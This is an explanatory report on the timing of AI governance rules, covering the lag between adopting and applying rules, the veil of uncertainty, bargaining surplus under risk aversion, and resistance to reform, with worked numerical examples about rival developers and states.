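# Timing and lag between adopting and implementing AI governance rules under uncertainty

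## What separates adopting a rule from applying it?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and company commitments that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules have at least two dates. The adoption date is when the parties agree on a rule by vote, signature or public commitment. The application date is when the rule's duties start to bind those it covers. The time between them is the implementation lag (L), which can range from zero to many years.

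When legislators, governments or companies that compete to build the most capable systems agree on a rule, they often do not know which of them will be ahead when it takes effect. This uncertainty can help them agree or prevent agreement, and it depends partly on the length of the lag. Legal scholars have written little about the dates on which rules take effect. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Posner and Gersen (2007) argue that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the benefits and costs arrive and therefore which groups gain.

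In late 2026 the abilities of leading AI systems change within months, while laws and treaties still take years. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out how states make treaties, was adopted in May 1969 but took legal effect only in January 1980. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, but under *Article 113* one group of its duties on high-risk systems applies only from December 2027, forty months later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development and assumes, without measuring the rate, that developers' computing power doubles every six months. If that rate held, developers would have about a hundred times as much computing power after forty months. By then both the systems and the leading companies could be quite different from the ones the drafters had in mind.

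### From negotiation to enforcement

Treaties go through more stages than most other rules, so they have the fullest set of terms for those stages. States first negotiate a text and then adopt it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines "adoption" narrowly, as the formal act that fixes the form and content of the text. At an international conference, adoption takes a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adopting the text does not commit any state to the treaty's duties, and often signing it does not either. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that a state is willing to continue, and the state commits itself when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs.

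A treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes binding law between the states that have consented to it, on the date or under the condition its text sets. If the text sets neither, the United Nations convention on treaties requires every negotiating state to consent first, so any one of them can block the treaty from starting. Treaties with many parties therefore commonly require a fixed number of ratifications instead, and some add a waiting period after the last required ratification.

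Even then, the rule may not yet require anyone to behave differently. In the European Union, a law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication, but particular duties can apply months or years later. Enforcement comes last and requires someone to check whether the parties do what they promised and someone to penalize breaches. Regulators and courts do this under domestic law, but no higher authority can compel great powers to comply. A company's voluntary commitment can skip most of these stages. If the text names no later date, the commitment is adopted and applies on the day the company publishes it.

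Negotiators control only part of a treaty's implementation lag. They can set a waiting period, but they can only guess how long legislatures will take to ratify the treaty. They can also tie the application date to a trigger (an event or a measured capability), in which case nobody knows at adoption how long the lag will be.

States have some obligations in the meantime. Under the United Nations convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to a treaty not yet in force, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed. The parties can also agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally. But a treaty does not normally apply to acts that a state completed before the treaty entered into force, so states have some room to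 rush acts through before then.

An example invented for this report shows the order of the stages. Two AI developers, Aster and Boreal, are considering a cap on the computing power either may use to train a single model.

| Month | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Talks on the cap begin | Negotiation |
| 14 | Both chief executives sign the text | Adoption |
| 17 | The second of the two boards approves it | Ratification |
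| 18 | The contract becomes legally binding | Entry into force |
| 26 | From this day neither developer may exceed the cap | Application date |
| 29 | Boreal secretly starts a training run above the cap | Breach |
| 32 | An auditor discovers the run | Enforcement |
| 34 | Aster restarts its own large-scale training | Enforcement (Aster's response) |

Here L is 12 months, from month 14 to month 26. In month 20 the contract already binds both companies, but the cap does not yet apply to either. Unless the contract includes an interim duty, Boreal could finish a run above the cap that month without breaching the contract.

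### Three intervals that people call delay

People who say AI rules suffer from "delay" may mean the 14 months of talks, the 12 months of lag, or the time Aster took to react to the breach. These have different causes, and shortening one does not by itself shorten the others.

Late adoption means that the parties take a long time to agree. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) studies this problem in the drafting of constitutions. Negotiators have private information, hold out for better terms and sometimes distrust each other for historical reasons. All of this raises decision costs, the costs of reaching an agreement. Ginsburg and Dixon weigh these against error costs, which arise when an early decision turns out to be wrong. Waiting can lower error costs because information arrives in the meantime.

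Drafters sometimes sign a text that leaves a hard question open. In a sample of 981 national constitutions, Ginsburg and Dixon found that 59 percent explicitly left at least one of 120 listed issues to ordinary legislation. In these cases, the parties have postponed the decision on that issue, so they have not yet adopted a rule to implement. The delay can look like an implementation lag because the document already exists and some of its effects lie in the future.

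During an implementation lag, the parties have settled a rule's content, but its duties do not yet apply. In *Legislative sunrises*, Fagan and Levmore use the term "sunrise" for legislation that applies new rules only in the distant future or after some anticipated event. They regard it as unusual because most good lawmaking takes effect at once or after a short transition. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* offers one reason to use a lag anyway, taking up a suggestion by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal that lawmakers who would refuse a difficult reform if it started immediately may accept it if it starts later.

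A slow response to a breach is a problem that arises after the application date. Gan divides the delay into the time needed to detect a secret advance and the time needed to restart work afterwards. Gan calls the restart time "implementation delay", but it is unrelated to the implementation lag, so "response delay" is a clearer name. In the example, detection took three months and the response delay was two. Suppose Boreal's secret run would have needed eight months to bring it level with Aster. Subtracting the two months for restarting leaves a response window of six months, within which Aster had to learn of the breach to act before the run succeeded. The auditor's report came in time, after three months.

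The length of that window can change. In Gan's illustrative scenario, both sides stop advancing but computing power keeps growing, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months to reach the leader if it cheated from the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it first complied for a year. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breach would therefore be fast enough at first, assuming the leader could restart at once, but too slow a year later.

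### Uncertainty about position and about stakes

The parties to a rule can be ignorant of two different things. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, separates deals about the share of a pie from deals about its size. "Post-AGI" means after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do.

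Positional uncertainty is uncertainty about how a rule's effects will be divided among the parties. When Aster and Boreal sign in month 14, neither knows which of them will have the stronger models in month 26, and the cap will constrain whichever developer could then exceed it more than the other.

Uncertainty about stakes is about how large the harms or gains would be, regardless of who is ahead. Aster and Boreal do not know whether a model above the cap could help someone shut down a power grid or would just be a better product.

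A party can have one kind of uncertainty without the other. A developer with a secure lead has little doubt about its position but may have no idea how dangerous its next model will be. News can also resolve one uncertainty without resolving the other. If Boreal publishes a model far stronger than anything Aster has, both learn who leads, but perhaps nothing about the danger.

The distinction affects what the parties can trade. In Forethought's account, a deal over shares benefits both sides because both dislike the risk of ending up with little, much as households benefit from pooling the risk of fire. A deal over size works when the parties value resources differently depending on how things turn out. For example, a farmer sells wheat before the harvest at a fixed price, and a speculator takes on the price risk in return for a higher expected profit.

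### Expected value, surplus and equilibrium

A few ideas from decision theory and bargaining theory make these trades precise. Suppose (own illustration) that without a cap, Aster and Boreal would race for a market worth 100, each with an even chance of winning all of it. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, which for each developer is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

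A risk-averse party prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same expected value. Boreal might be risk-averse because a loss would close the company, and no victory could make up for that. If Boreal values a guaranteed 40 exactly as much as the gamble, then 40 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. We assume the same is true of Aster.

The disagreement payoff is what a party expects to get without an agreement. For each developer it is the gamble, which is worth a sure 40. If an agreement lets the two divide the market with certainty, 20 is left after each receives its 40. This remainder is the bargaining surplus. Any division that gives each more than 40 leaves both better off than the race would. If neither minded risk, each would value the gamble at 50 and the surplus would be zero. The agreement would then have to create value another way, such as by preventing an accident.

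The estimated surplus depends heavily on the assumed attitude to risk. Forethought imagines the United States and China with even chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one party impose its will on all others. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, because the average of 10⁴ and 10⁰ on that scale is 10². An even split would guarantee each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much. But a power indifferent to risk would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly prefer it to the even split.

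Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a cost of 100 due in one year counts as about 91 today, and one due in two years counts as about 83. A longer implementation lag therefore makes both the costs and the benefits of a rule look smaller when it is signed.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome need not be good for anyone. In Gan's example, two countries, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to pause AI development or advance. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

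| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, and the follower faces the same payoffs, so without monitoring the only equilibrium is a race that gives each country 1.0, which is also the disagreement payoff. Mutual restraint would give each country 1.5 more, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and strategic control behind them.

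Monitoring can add a second equilibrium, in which both countries comply. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both payoffs fall back to 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Compliance yields the same, so neither country gains by cheating on a partner that complies. Each country pays for the monitoring either way, so that cost does not affect the comparison. The race remains an equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to advance still does worse by holding back alone.

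## Why can not knowing who will be ahead make agreement easier?

Suppose Aster and Boreal, the two AI developers in the earlier example, must choose between two rules (own illustration). Rule X lets each company keep its safety research to itself, and is worth 70 to whichever company is ahead and 20 to the other. Rule Y makes both publish that research, and is worth 60 to the leader and 50 to the follower. Rule Y creates more value in total, 110 against 90, but if Aster knows it will lead, it prefers X. Boreal would have to pay Aster more than 10 to make it prefer Y, and rivals often have no safe way to make such a payment.

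If neither company knows who will lead, the payment becomes unnecessary. With even chances, X is worth an average of 45 to each company and Y an average of 55, so both choose Y without having become more generous or more cautious. The chances do not have to be equal. If Aster leads with probability p, X is worth 20 + 50p to it and Y is worth 50 + 10p, so Aster prefers Y as long as p is below 0.75. The same limit applies to Boreal's chance of leading, so both prefer Y when Aster's chance is between 25 and 75 percent.

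### How constitutions led to the idea of a veil

Economists first worked this idea out for constitutions. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) describes a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which issues the group will later vote on. The more people who must consent, the less often the group will decide against him. But bargaining also takes longer, and it becomes very difficult near unanimity because each voter can hold out for better terms. He picks the rule that minimizes the combined burden of bargaining and of decisions that go against him.

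A person choosing a voting rule cannot tell whether he will win or lose a given vote, so he expects to be on each side some of the time. A rule that favours one faction could easily hurt him, so the rule he picks for himself also suits the others. Buchanan and Tullock compare him to someone discussing the rules of a game before play starts. No player knows which rule will help whom in a particular round, so they all have reason to want a good game for the average player.

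They also list what would have to be true for a self-interested person to push for a partisan rule instead:

1. He can predict what issues will come up.
2. He can predict how the best general rule would settle at least one of them.
3. He expects to dislike some of those results.
4. Another rule would give him better results on those issues.
5. His gain there exceeds whatever the partisan rule costs him on all other issues, including ones he has not foreseen.
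6. Everyone else can be brought to agree to it.

Buchanan and Tullock accept that the first four conditions may often hold. The fifth requires a person to know almost everything about the future. Their argument relies heavily on the sixth, which follows from their assumption that a constitution needs unanimous consent. Where a majority can impose a rule on everyone else, a faction needs to satisfy only the first five.

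The phrase "veil of uncertainty" comes from a later book, *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan 1985), which traces the uncertainty to two features of rules, their generality and their permanence. To illustrate generality, the book describes a dairy farmer who will almost certainly oppose a cut in the support price for milk, because he can see what it would cost him. He might still support a rule that ends political interference with all prices, since he would lose on milk but gain on much of what he buys, and he cannot easily tell whether he would come out ahead. Permanence has a similar effect. A requirement to balance the budget means little if it covers a single year, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to predict whom it will hurt.

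Hamlin (2021), in *The rule of rules*, includes both features in a definition he offers on behalf of Buchanan, who never published an explicit one. He defines a rule as an authoritative influence on behaviour that operates across individuals, circumstances and time. A twenty-year cap on computing power for all developers fits that definition, and the company it ends up constraining may not be today's leader, whereas a one-off order to stop a named company's next training run is hardly a rule and leaves little doubt about whom it will constrain. Legislators can add to the uncertainty by delaying when a rule takes effect.

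Brennan and Buchanan expect people behind such a veil to avoid arrangements that could end in disaster. They imagine a community that picks one member at random and lets that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen has the same chance of being picked, so the arrangement favours nobody in advance. They argue that citizens would still almost surely reject it, because the harm they could suffer far outweighs what they could gain from holding the power.

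### Real ignorance and imagined ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know nothing about their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1955. As Forethought summarises his result, people who maximise their expected utility behind a complete veil would unanimously choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. Rawls thought they would instead choose the arrangement under which the worst-off person does best.

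Harsanyi and Rawls can disagree about simple cases. Suppose (own illustration) that one arrangement gives the leader a utility of 90 and the follower 30, while another gives each of them 50. Harsanyi's chooser, who weights the two positions equally, takes the first because its average is 60. Rawls's chooser takes the second because nobody falls below 50. So even when people have no idea which position they will hold, we can't tell what they would agree on without knowing how they choose under uncertainty.

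Brennan and Buchanan emphasise that their own veil requires no pretence. Critics of Rawls had asked whether real people can reason as if they did not know who they are. People who face a general and lasting rule know who they are and can pursue their own interests as usual, but they cannot reliably forecast how the rule will affect them. This ignorance is partial, and Brennan and Buchanan treat the veil as something that rule-makers can approach but never fully reach. It matches Rawls's veil only in the limiting case, where a person can predict nothing about his own position.

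An experimenter could ask volunteers which rule they would want if they did not know whether they would be ahead or behind. Their answers would reveal something about what people consider fair, but much less about bargaining. A volunteer answering a questionnaire faces no opponent who can refuse, hold out or lie about its chances, and he gives up nothing if he turns out to be ahead. Even an experiment with real money and real uncertainty would reveal little about a treaty unless participants could negotiate and reject each other's offers.

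The political scientist Oran Young brought the partial veil into the study of international regimes. *The Study of International Regimes*, by Levy and colleagues, defines these as agreed principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that govern how actors deal with each other on a specific issue, such as the ozone layer. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young asks why states manage to form regimes for some cross-border problems and fail on others that look similar, and proposes a model he calls institutional bargaining. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he distinguishes the veil of uncertainty from Rawls's version, because negotiators know which state they represent but have difficulty predicting how a particular arrangement will affect its interests over time. Young does not expect the veil alone to produce agreement, and thinks leadership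 by individual negotiators is also critical to whether the bargaining succeeds.

### How much is an early deal worth?

Unlike these writers, Forethought puts a number on the gain from agreeing early. It varies the odds in its race between the United States and China, in which each country ends up with either 10,000 units of resources or 1. The two countries agree on the odds, and each values resources on a logarithmic scale.

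Let p be the chance that the United States wins. On the logarithmic scale, the larger prize counts as 4 and the smaller as 0, so for the United States the race has an expected value of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10^(4p) units. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)) units.

Subtracting both amounts from the 10,000 units gives the bargaining surplus:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

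| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, both sides do better with almost any division of resources than with a race, whether the United States gets 1 percent or 99 percent. The United States would still accept an even split if its chance of winning were as high as about 92 percent, because a total loss is so bad on a logarithmic scale. If its chance is 99 percent, a deal remains possible in principle, but the United States would insist on at least 91 percent of the resources.

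### Why waiting makes the surplus smaller

Forethought shows that the surplus shrinks on average as the odds change, whatever the odds are today, even though it grows when they move closer to even.

Its argument starts from the fact that rational parties cannot expect their own estimate, p, to move in a particular direction. If both expected tomorrow's news to raise p, they would have raised it already. Today's p is therefore the average of its possible values tomorrow, which makes p what mathematicians call a martingale.

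The rest of the argument depends on the shape of the surplus, which is an upside-down bowl when plotted against p, fairly flat near even odds and steep toward the edges. (Its second derivative is −16 ln²(10) × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), which is negative for every p.) A step toward the edge therefore lowers the surplus by more than an equal step toward the middle raises it.

For example, suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance today, and that tomorrow's news will make it either 70 or 90 percent with equal probability (own illustration, using Forethought's formula). The surplus is 8,409 today. Tomorrow it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. Waiting a day therefore lowers the two countries' expected surplus by 724.

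The two countries do not lose equally, which gives one of them a reason to hold out. The surplus shrinks because both countries' prospects in the race improve on average, but the leader's improve far more. In the example, the certainty equivalent of the United States rises from 1,585 to an average of 2,306, while China's rises only from about 6 to 9. If the two always divide the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at 6,091, so it prefers to wait. China would get 4,211 units today but values the gamble over tomorrow's terms at only 3,759, so it wants to sign at once.

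Forethought finds that when the rule for dividing the surplus is fixed, the country that is behind wants the early deal and the leader has reason to hold out. One might instead expect the country that is behind to stall, hoping that the odds will turn.

China can respond by offering better terms. If it gives up another 350 units today, the United States gets 6,139, which is more than the 6,091 it expects from waiting. China keeps 3,861, which is also more than it expects from waiting. Any transfer between about 301 and 452 units would leave both countries better off than waiting. Forethought sees this as an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the advantage. It concludes that both countries should prefer to make a deal early.

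The conclusion holds in the example, but by a small margin. Forethought says the side payment is funded by the surplus that delay would destroy, but only 151 of the 724 units are available for it. If the countries can still make a deal tomorrow, they will divide the same 10,000 units then, so signing today only spares them the gamble over tomorrow's terms. A modest bargaining cost or a small disagreement about the odds could use up the 151 units. The case for signing quickly is much stronger if waiting might prevent any deal, for instance because one country wins the race overnight.

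### Do the parties fear losing enough?

The surplus disappears if neither country minds risk, because the minimum amounts they would accept then add up to 10,001 units at any odds. Forethought's result therefore depends on risk aversion, to a degree that varies with which country is risk-averse. The first row of the table shows Forethought's case, and the other two are this report's own illustrations with the same prizes.

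| Attitudes to risk | Surplus at p = 0.50 | At p = 0.90 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are risk-averse (logarithmic scale) | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 |
| Only the side with chance 1 − p is risk-averse | 4,900 | 997 | 99 |
| Neither is risk-averse | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Agreement creates a surplus even if only one side is risk-averse, because that side will give the other something to avoid the gamble. But if the side that is ahead does not mind risk, the surplus is much smaller once the odds are no longer even.

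The gain from agreeing also depends on the size of the gamble. Forethought gives a milder example in which one person will get 100 units and the other 25, with even odds of who gets more. Both value resources by their square root, a gentler form of risk aversion than the logarithm. Each values the gamble at about 56 units, while sharing equally would give each 62.5. Together they gain about 12.5 units out of a total of 125, or 10 percent, compared with 98 percent in the superpower example.

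Forethought assumes that the two powers are averse to this kind of risk, and picks the logarithmic scale for concreteness. For governments, the assumption is plausible on the losing side, because a state that another state can dominate may lose its independence, and no extra share of the world's resources from winning makes up for that. It is less clear that leaders would settle for half when they could have everything, particularly if they believe that their rival must never win or if they value being first for its own sake. If both sides cared about the square of their resources, so that each additional unit mattered more than the last, each would value an even gamble at 7,071 units (own illustration), and no division of 10,000 units could satisfy both.

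Companies are a harder case. An investor who owns shares in both Aster and Boreal hardly minds which of them wins, and may prefer whatever maximizes their combined value. A founder whose wealth and reputation are tied up in one company has much more to fear from losing. A developer that will run out of money unless it wins has little to lose, so it may prefer the race. Members of the same board could disagree about a deal for these reasons alone.

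The choice between rules X and Y at the start did not depend on any of this. Aster and Boreal both chose Y because it created more value in total and neither knew who would receive the larger share, so each expected to get more from Y on average. Forethought's powers divide a fixed amount, so they can gain only certainty by agreeing. If a proposed AI rule would prevent accidents or save wasted effort, then, uncertainty about position can help even parties that do not mind risk to agree. If the rule only divides a fixed gain, uncertainty helps only when at least one party dislikes risk.

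### Do the people who write rules really face a veil?

In *Magna Carta Club*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that some constitutional rules may be made behind a veil, by people who don't know whom the rules will favor, but he argues that most permanently lock in political advantages that somebody already has. He draws his evidence from the United States Constitution. He also proposed going through the 37 paragraphs of a translation of Magna Carta with his readers to see which theory predicted them better, but the post gives no result.

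The Constitution drafted in 1787 is good evidence for his argument. Small states knew they were small, and they obtained equal votes in the Senate, which no amendment can take from a state without its consent. Slaveholding states knew what they had to protect, and they obtained a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The people with most at stake in that clause had no say in it. Voting in the colonies had largely been limited to men who owned property, perhaps a quarter to a half of all adult men.

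Other parts of the same document fit the veil theory better. Seats in the House of Representatives follow population, which is recounted every ten years, and the delegates could not be sure which states would grow fastest. A state that was large in 1787 might have lost influence under the rule it voted for. A single convention can therefore support both theories, depending on how well the delegates could predict who would benefit from each clause. A proper test would sort the clauses by that predictability before looking at how the delegates voted. Counting the clauses that favoured somebody would not be enough, since nearly every rule turns out to favour somebody.

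Buchanan and Tullock anticipated much of the objection. They wrote that members of a dominant group who know they are dominant would never, on economic grounds, choose rules that give everyone else an equal part in government. They thought their theory had little relevance to a society with sharp and lasting divisions between classes, races or religions, where one side already dominates. But they thought it could apply to people who started out unequal, as long as they could move between groups, so that no coalition could count on lasting.

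For AI, whether a veil helps depends on how easily the ranking of developers or countries can change before a rule binds. In the example with rules X and Y, Aster supports the better rule until its chance of leading reaches 75 percent. A company that is ahead today but could plausibly be overtaken is below that limit. A company whose rivals cannot obtain advanced chips may be well above it, in which case a veil will not persuade it to support the better rule.

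### Signing before anyone understands the deal

One drawback of a veil is that people who do not know their future position often know little else about the future either. Forethought regards this as the main argument against its own proposal. It worries that people will later realise they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time. Someone who insures a house that never burns down loses money but has not made this mistake. Forethought compares the people it worries about to children, whom we do not allow to marry or take on debt because we suspect they do not fully understand what they would be giving up.

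Its historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Some people understood better than others what the vouchers were worth. Most were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up extremely rich.

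Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly with private deals in mind:

- Only parties that can demonstrate a real understanding of the stakes may sign.
- A court or an agreed AI system can later void a deal if a party seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time.
- Nobody may commit more than a set fraction of their future resources, such as 10 percent.
- Some uses of the resources, such as building weapons, remain off limits whoever ends up owning them.

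Forethought also considers a time limit for deals between great powers. A first agreement might cover only resources likely to become useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. Forethought points out that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. It suggests that this may have made the treaty possible.

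These safeguards reduce the damage from a bad deal, but some also reduce the value of a good one. A country that falls behind will be tempted to claim that it misjudged the terms, and Forethought admits that a real mistake is hard to tell from ordinary regret. By the time a renewal date arrives, the parties may know who is stronger, and the new terms will reflect that. They may even race to be in the best position for the next round, which could undo the first deal. A cap is more predictable because everyone knows from the start how much is at risk, but a 10 percent cap on a power-sharing agreement would leave the other 90 percent to be decided by the race.

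Forethought still favours allowing some early deals. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states, and not only because both parties would gain. If one government controlled everything, it could impose its own values and nobody could leave. Having two or more powers would allow comparison, as well as trade between people with different moral views. But Forethought also thinks these deals would be the hardest to achieve, since no higher authority could make the winner keep its word.

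The model leaves out the downside of signing too early. It treats the 10,000 units as known, so waiting can only reveal who will get them. In practice, parties that wait also learn what they are dividing and how dangerous it is. They would do best to sign when they know a lot about the stakes but still little about who will be ahead. Safety tests that apply to every developer's models could help them reach that point sooner, because the tests can show how dangerous a capability is without showing who will dominate.

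## When does uncertainty make agreement harder?

When choosing between rules X and Y, neither developer knew who would lead, so both judged the rules by their average results. Often, though, some parties already know how a rule will affect them while the rest have to guess. A majority can then reject a rule that a majority would have liked once it was in place.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, explain how this happens. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know they will gain 0.2 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 0.2 and forty will lose 0.2, but none of the sixty knows which group he belongs to. Each of them therefore expects

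(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left sixty people better off and created more gains (12) than losses (8). Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk, and everyone knows exactly how many people will win and lose.

The reform fails only when the forty sure winners know who they are and the other sixty remain uncertain, because those sixty then face much worse odds. If none of the 100 voters knew anything about their own fate, each would expect to gain 0.04 and the reform would pass unanimously (own calculation). It would also pass, by 60 to 40, if everyone knew.

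Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake. In a second example, ten voters know they will gain 0.3. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the ninety expects a small gain of about 0.015, so everyone votes yes, and the seventy who lose regret it.

Fernandez and Rodrik argue that the two mistakes do not cancel out. Once a reform starts, people find out how they fare, and the seventy losers can repeal it. If voters reject a reform, they learn nothing about how they would have fared, so the sixty doubtful voters in the first example would vote no every time. Voters who foresee a repeal may also reject a reform that they would support if it were permanent, because they would not recover the money they spend adapting to it. The economist Antonio Ciccone weakens this part of the argument in a comment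 also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004). He points out that people move into the activities that a reform rewards, and those who have moved will vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it under certainty.

If each of the sixty winners gave up 0.14 to compensate the forty losers, each loser could receive 0.21 and everyone would be better off (own illustration). But after the vote the winners are a majority, and they can cancel the payments. Voters who expect this will discount the promise of compensation.

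As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments there opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policies. This pattern fits the model, but it could also have arisen because the firms that the reforms ruined were no longer there to object.

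An AI law could meet the same resistance if a few large developers know they can afford to comply while hundreds of smaller firms cannot tell whether they will survive it. The argument applies when the outcome depends on how many people are on each side, and those who care more cannot easily gain more influence. It matters less when Aster and Boreal negotiate alone, because each has a veto and only needs to expect a gain for itself to agree.

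### When both sides expect to win

Forethought's analysis of a race between the United States and China assumes that the two countries agree on each side's chance of winning. In practice, each may overestimate its own chance, so that the two estimates add up to more than 100 percent. Scholars of war, including Wittman (2009), call this mutual optimism and consider it a cause of conflict.

On Forethought's logarithmic scale, a country accepts an even split of the 10,000 units unless it puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 percent. If both countries are more confident than that, their demands add up to more than 10,000 units and no division can satisfy both (own calculation). If both are less confident, they can still agree even when their estimates are badly wrong. For example, two countries that each put their own chance at 85 percent would each settle for about 2,512 units, which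 leaves almost half of the total to bargain over.

Countries that don't mind risk won't accept less than they expect to gain from racing. If each puts its own chance of winning at 51 percent, each values the race at about 5,100 units, and together they demand about 200 more than there are to divide. Any shared overconfidence is enough to prevent a deal, unless the agreement also creates something of value, such as a lower risk of disaster.

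Mutual optimism also weakens the case for signing early. Forethought showed that news reduces the expected surplus when the countries agree on the odds. But if each is 95 percent sure of winning, there is no surplus to lose, and news that corrects their estimates can create one. If a public test of both countries' systems persuaded them that the odds were even, the least each would accept would fall from 6,310 units to 100.

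Secrecy makes this kind of correction difficult. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. It concludes that people with access only to public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on, and it reports that deception was common in the game even after players had agreed to slow down. These findings are the recollections of three facilitators, so they are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that a rival's own account of its progress will do little to reduce uncertainty.

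### Should countries sign before or after they learn?

Economists have studied a similar question about pollution treaties, which countries can negotiate before or after scientists find out which of them has most to gain from cleaner air. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, conclude that countries should negotiate before, because similar countries form coalitions more easily and countries are more alike while none of them knows how it will fare. Better science before the negotiations could therefore leave them worse off.

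In a later paper also titled *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo reconstruct the model and test how far the conclusion holds. In their case with three countries, each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Cutting y units costs a country y²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while a country outside the treaty considers only its own. The payoffs below are this report's calculations from their formula.

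| | Country that gains 1 per unit | Country that gains 2 | Country that gains 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| This country stays out and the other two join | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 |

If the countries negotiate after learning how much each one gains, the one that gains least stays out, because joining would give it 0 instead of 10.5. The other two cannot sustain a treaty by themselves, because the middle country would get 9.5 from it, less than the 10 it gets with no treaty. No treaty forms, and the three countries receive 29 in total.

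If the countries decide on membership before learning and choose their cuts afterwards, each expects an average across the three positions of 18 if it joins and 17 if it stays out. All three therefore join and receive 54 in total. If they must also choose their cuts before learning, joining and staying out are both worth exactly 18, and the treaty holds only because the model assumes that a country joins when the two are equal.

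Neither version allows a country to withdraw later, although the one that gains least would certainly want to. The advantage of early negotiation also shrinks in larger groups. With four or more countries and no side payments, three join if they negotiate before learning and two if they negotiate after, which is a small difference in a world of nearly 200 states.

Side payments can reverse the result. After learning, the three countries need at least 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to stay in the treaty. These total 51, and the treaty produces 54, so the country that gains most can pay the one that gains least to join. Finus and Pintassilgo find that in groups of ten or more, countries that can make such payments do best when they learn first, because their differences increase the gains from cooperating.

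The type of uncertainty matters too. Suppose the three countries know they will benefit equally but don't know whether each unit of cuts is worth 1 or 3 to each of them, with even chances (own illustration). All three join whether they negotiate before or after finding out. If they find out before choosing their cuts, they can match the cuts to the benefit and expect 22.5 each. Otherwise, they choose cuts for the average case and expect only 18 each. Learning helps here because the countries can choose better cuts and their interests stay the same.

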